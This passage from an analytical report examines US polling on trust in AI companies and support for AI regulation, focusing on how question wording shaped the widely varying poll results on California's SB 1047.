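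Democrats (43%) were more likely than Republicans (33%) to agree, though that gap barely exceeds its margin of error of about 9 points. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) later reported the opposite pattern in views of OpenAI, whose reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. OpenAI is only one company, but if views of the industry shifted in similar ways, the overall result could stay steady while agreement fell in one party and rose in the other.

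Most of YouGov's later questions about trust are about the technology and leave out the companies that make it:

| Field dates | What people judged | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 19–21, 2024 | Companies will develop AI responsibly | 28% | 61% |
| Nov. 27–Dec. 3, 2024 | AI can make ethical decisions | | 58% |
| December 10–13, 2024 | The AI industry acts in Americans' best interests | 37% | 49% |
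| February 13–16, 2026 | AI in general | 35% | 58% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | AI can make ethical decisions | 23% | 64% |

The February 2026 figures come from a poll for *The Economist* by YouGov (2026), and the last row comes from YouGov's *AI* (2026). Only the two results on ethical decisions are comparable. Distrust rose 6 points between them, just outside the margin of error, so Americans probably trusted AI's ethical judgment a little less in 2026 than in late 2024.

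A yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup covers the period more evenly. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI cooled in 2026 after improving for two years, including the year after the departures. Semafor reported that 27% of respondents in the 2026 survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. That is close to YouGov's 28% from March 2024, but "businesses" includes shops and banks that use chatbots, not only AI companies.

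In a YouGov poll for CBS News on May 13–15, 2026, large majorities thought AI companies were promoting the technology to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. CBS News reported that two-thirds of adults thought government policy probably or definitely would not ensure that people used AI appropriately.

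## Support for regulation and safety testing, and the effect of question wording

In September 2024, 72% of Americans told YouGov that the AI industry should be more regulated, though most doubted that year that the government could regulate AI effectively. Support for one particular bill, SB 1047, ranged from 28% to 78% in polls taken between May and September, mostly because pollsters described the bill differently.

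### YouGov's question on 40 industries

YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2024), a poll conducted September 9–12, found that 49% of Americans wanted AI "much more" regulated and 23% "somewhat more". Only 5% wanted less regulation, and 14% weren't sure. AI had the highest combined share wanting more regulation of the 40 industries, ahead of pharmaceuticals at 66%, but that lead is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 5 points.

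Each person saw a random half of the list, so only 1,124 people rated AI. The margin of error on the 72% is therefore 3.4 points; it would have been 2.4 if everyone had rated AI.

YouGov has asked the question in the same words since February 2023. The table leaves out a 2025 wave, in which 71% wanted more regulation of AI.

| Field dates | People who rated AI | AI more regulated | AI much more regulated | Democrats, much more | Independents, much more | Republicans, much more | "Technology" more regulated |
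|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 3–10, 2023 | 874 | 58% | 33% | 32% | 32% | 35% | 49% |
| Sept. 9–12, 2024 | 1,124 | 72% | 49% | 61% | 48% | 37% | 53% |
| March 17–20, 2026 | 683 | 79% | 59% | 69% | 55% | 57% | 53% |

Based on the printed figures in YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2023), the share of Americans wanting more regulation of AI had risen 14 points by September 2024. YouGov reports a rise of 15 points, presumably from unrounded numbers. The rise is about three times the 5-point margin of error, and YouGov found no change as large for any other industry. All of the growth was in the "much more" answer. The share who were unsure barely changed, while the shares wanting no change or less regulation fell by a combined 13 points.

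Democrats and independents account for most of the increase from 2023 to 2024 in the share of Americans who wanted AI much more regulated. That share almost doubled among Democrats, while among Republicans it went from 35% to 37%.

Nineteen months is too long a gap to attribute the change to any one event. In that time OpenAI released GPT-4, hundreds of executives and researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and OpenAI's board fired and rehired Sam Altman. The resignations of May 2024 and the fight over SB 1047 came only at the end of that period. Answers to a different YouGov question, about AI in the workplace, hint that the change came late, because support for regulation was the same in March and July 2023 and higher by August 2024.

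The later waves give slightly better evidence of the veto's effect. The 71% in 2025 was practically the same as the 72% before it, so neither the veto nor the campaign around the bill seems to have had a lasting effect on this answer. The rise to 79% in YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) exceeds its margin of error of 5.4 points. Republicans' answers changed most this time. The share of Republicans wanting much more regulation rose by 20 points from September 2024, with a margin of error of about 12 points on the change.

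In September 2024, 72% of adults wanted more regulation of AI, but only 53% wanted more regulation of "technology", though the poll asked both questions on the same days with the same answer options. Because of this 19-point gap, the September figure for AI is not comparable with the 58% who wanted more regulation of the technology industry in March. Comparing them would misleadingly suggest a 14-point rise over the months in which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI.

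### A poll for a co-sponsor of SB 1047

People can support "more regulation" in a poll without choosing a rule or accepting its drawbacks. On September 11–13, YouGov asked 1,136 registered voters nationwide about a specific bill, in a poll for Economic Security Project Action.

YouGov first told voters that the California legislature had passed a bill on AI that could have national effects. The bill would require companies developing the most powerful systems to test them for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards. The state's attorney general could hold companies accountable if they did neither. After this description, 78% of voters supported the bill (54% of all voters strongly), 12% opposed it and 10% weren't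 sure.

YouGov's description of SB 1047 fairly summarizes what supporters thought the bill would do, but it contains no reason to oppose it. It does not mention the cost of compliance, the worry that developers would stop sharing their models openly, or OpenAI's and Nancy Pelosi's opposition. Few voters outside California probably knew much about the bill, so most respondents would have had to think of objections themselves.

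YouGov then asked whether Governor Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no "not sure" option. 80% chose "sign it" and 20% chose "reject it". Removing "not sure" added 2 points to support and 8 points to opposition. If nobody who had already taken a side switched, four out of five undecided voters chose "reject it". The ratio of supporters to opponents fell from 6.5 to 1 on the first question to 4 to 1 on the second.

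The change of subject may explain some of that shift, since a voter can like a bill and still think Congress should deal with the matter. Economic Security Project Action put the 80% in its headline, which was the larger number, although the bill's lead was smaller on that question. Its California director, Teri Olle, said the polling showed "the vast majority of the public doesn't trust Big Tech to regulate themselves", but neither of the two published questions was about trust.

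The evidence on trust came from an earlier poll of Californians, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). It found in May that 66% of respondents distrusted technology companies to focus adequately on safety, which the press release slightly overstated as "over two-thirds".

### Polls that gave both sides' arguments

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians about the bill several times that summer, usually including arguments against the bill in its questions. On July 9, AIPI told 1,000 people that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. It said that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents expected needless red tape that would drive companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers most. After hearing both sides, 59% supported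 the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% weren't sure.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published the full results in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI also asked whether Newsom should sign or veto the bill, but let people say they weren't sure. It found that 52% wanted him to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% weren't sure. Support could therefore have been reported as 52% or, excluding those who weren't sure, as 79%, which is almost exactly what YouGov found in September when it made people choose.

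AIPI was less careful in its press release than in its questionnaire. The release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, describes support as "even higher" among Democrats (71%) and independents (51%), although 51% is below the overall figure of 59%, and it omits the 44% support among Republicans. It also reports 73% support for making companies test whether large models can cause catastrophic harm. The full results give 67% for that item and 73% for emergency shutdown, so AIPI seems to have copied the wrong line.

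The release put support among tech workers at 64%. After the Assembly vote, Senator Wiener's office wrote on the California State Senate website that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. AIPI did not say how many tech workers it had polled. Even if they made up a fifth of the sample, their margin of error would be about 11 points, so a 5-point difference from the general public means little.

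On August 4–5, AIPI asked about amendments that Anthropic had proposed. AIPI's *Poll* reports that 65% supported the bill as it stood and 25% opposed it. It also reports that 69% thought the law should enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% agreed with Anthropic that companies should be liable only after a catastrophe. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the unamended bill. Colson reads a lot into these answers, since few people can have had an opinion on the design of a liability rule before AIPI described the options.

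The bill had not clearly become more popular since July. Support rose 6 points, but opposition rose 5, because fewer people were unsure. A third poll later in August found 70% support, but Wiener had amended the bill by then, so comparing that figure with the earlier 59% would partly mean comparing two different bills.

The fairest poll on the bill surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on September 13–14. AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. They described the bill in drier terms, as a set of safety protocols, audits and compliance certificates, with a new state board to regulate large models. They also gave the opponents' argument first, whereas the July poll had given the supporters' first. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the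 bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 53% supported it.

Support shrank as the poll went on. After hearing further arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. AIPI then listed prominent people and groups on each side, and the gap narrowed to 48% against 33%. The respondents were the same throughout, so a change of sample does not explain the decline, but asking whom people "agree more with" differs slightly from asking whether they "support" something.

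Between the second question and the third, agreement with the supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans (46% and 47%). Respondents learned in the third question that Pelosi opposed the bill and Elon Musk supported it. This probably explains some of the drop among Democrats, although the arguments on each side had also changed.

### The Chamber of Commerce's poll

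Opponents of SB 1047 had their own poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), which reported that 28% of likely California voters supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. Adam Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, interviewed 1,005 people online on August 9–12. His memo names no client, but it is the poll that the California Chamber of Commerce was publicizing just before the final votes. The American Prospect obtained the Chamber's results, and the dates, percentages and question match the memo.

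Before asking people about SB 1047, Bold Decision told them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, in a state that had about 18 million jobs. It then described the bill as a law that would create a state agency to determine how AI models can be developed, and would require "small startup companies" to pay fines of potentially tens of millions of dollars if they didn't carry out orders from "state bureaucrats". It added that some people said such rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. It did not mention safety, testing or any harm that the bill was meant to prevent.

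A spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. This is partly true. The bill allowed large fines, and when Bold Decision polled, it still included a new Frontier Model Division, which Wiener removed on August 15. But SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, and the final text capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power. A company fined $20 million for a first violation would have spent at least $200 million on computing, and most voters would not think of such a company as a small startup.

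Wiener called it a "push poll" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Strictly, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey and sent to many thousands of people. This was a real survey, but its leading question made it a poor guide to opinion. The Chamber had not yet published the wording when the result first appeared in Politico's California newsletter, so readers could not judge it.

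The poll's wording does not support Rosenblatt's claim that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and cost jobs. None of the five published questions asked whether respondents had this concern, though Bold Decision had told them that some people did.

### Wording or people?

| Field dates, 2024 | Sponsor and pollster | People asked | What they heard | Support | Oppose |
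|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm; David Binder Research | 800 likely California voters | Supporters' description | 77% | |
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Both sides' arguments | 59% | 20% |
| August 4–5 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Wording not in the press release | 65% | 25% |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce; Bold Decision | 1,005 likely California voters | Opponents' description | 28% | 46% |
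| September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action; YouGov | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Supporters' description | 78% | 12% |
| September 11–13 | Same poll, forced choice on signing | Same voters | Supporters' description | 80% | 20% |
| September 13–14 | AIPI, with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides' arguments | 62% | 25% |

The May poll suggests that little of the disagreement arose because YouGov polled the whole country while the other firms polled only California. In that poll, David Binder Research used almost the same description as YouGov did four months later, and got 77% where YouGov got 78%. It contacted people from the voter file by phone, email and text, whereas YouGov's respondents were volunteers from an opt-in panel. The simpler explanation for the similar results is that people were reacting to the same words, though several differences between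 the samples could have cancelled out by coincidence.

AIPI and Bold Decision both polled California voters online within eight days of each other, but they worded their questions differently. Their figures for support differ by 37 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points on that difference.

Californians who answered AIPI's July question also heard that the bill might drive companies out of the state and hurt small developers, but only 20% opposed it. The opponents' arguments alone therefore don't explain the Chamber's result of 46%. Bold Decision had also left out the bill's purpose and presented the fines on startups as a fact.

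Olle found it telling that the Chamber "still couldn't muster a majority opposition" with such a question. That is a reasonable point, but it applies to her side too, since a question with no opposing case ought to produce high support. The supporters' best evidence is the 62% to 25% result in the poll that Ball helped write. Opponents can fairly reply that this support was soft, because it fell below half by the end of the same poll. Both sides could be right, since most respondents were hearing of the bill for the first time.

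The Chamber also argued that voters preferred federal rules. Bold Decision found that 51% thought AI policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In AIPI's September poll, 47% said California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% said that only the federal government should regulate AI. These results are compatible, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want a state law if there is no federal one. AIPI's question was more relevant to the choice Newsom faced, because Congress had not passed a law like SB 1047.

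### Who should do the testing

Later polling has also found large majorities in favor of safety rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey, apparently from 2025, that asked people to weigh safety against speed. 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Gallup did not specify which rules it meant.

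It also asked who should test AI systems before release, and people could pick more than one answer. Independent experts were chosen by 72%, the government by 48% and the companies themselves by 37%. SB 1047 would have left the testing to developers, subject to a yearly outside audit. The voters who backed the bill in YouGov's poll were told that companies would run the tests, but the poll didn't let them choose a different tester.
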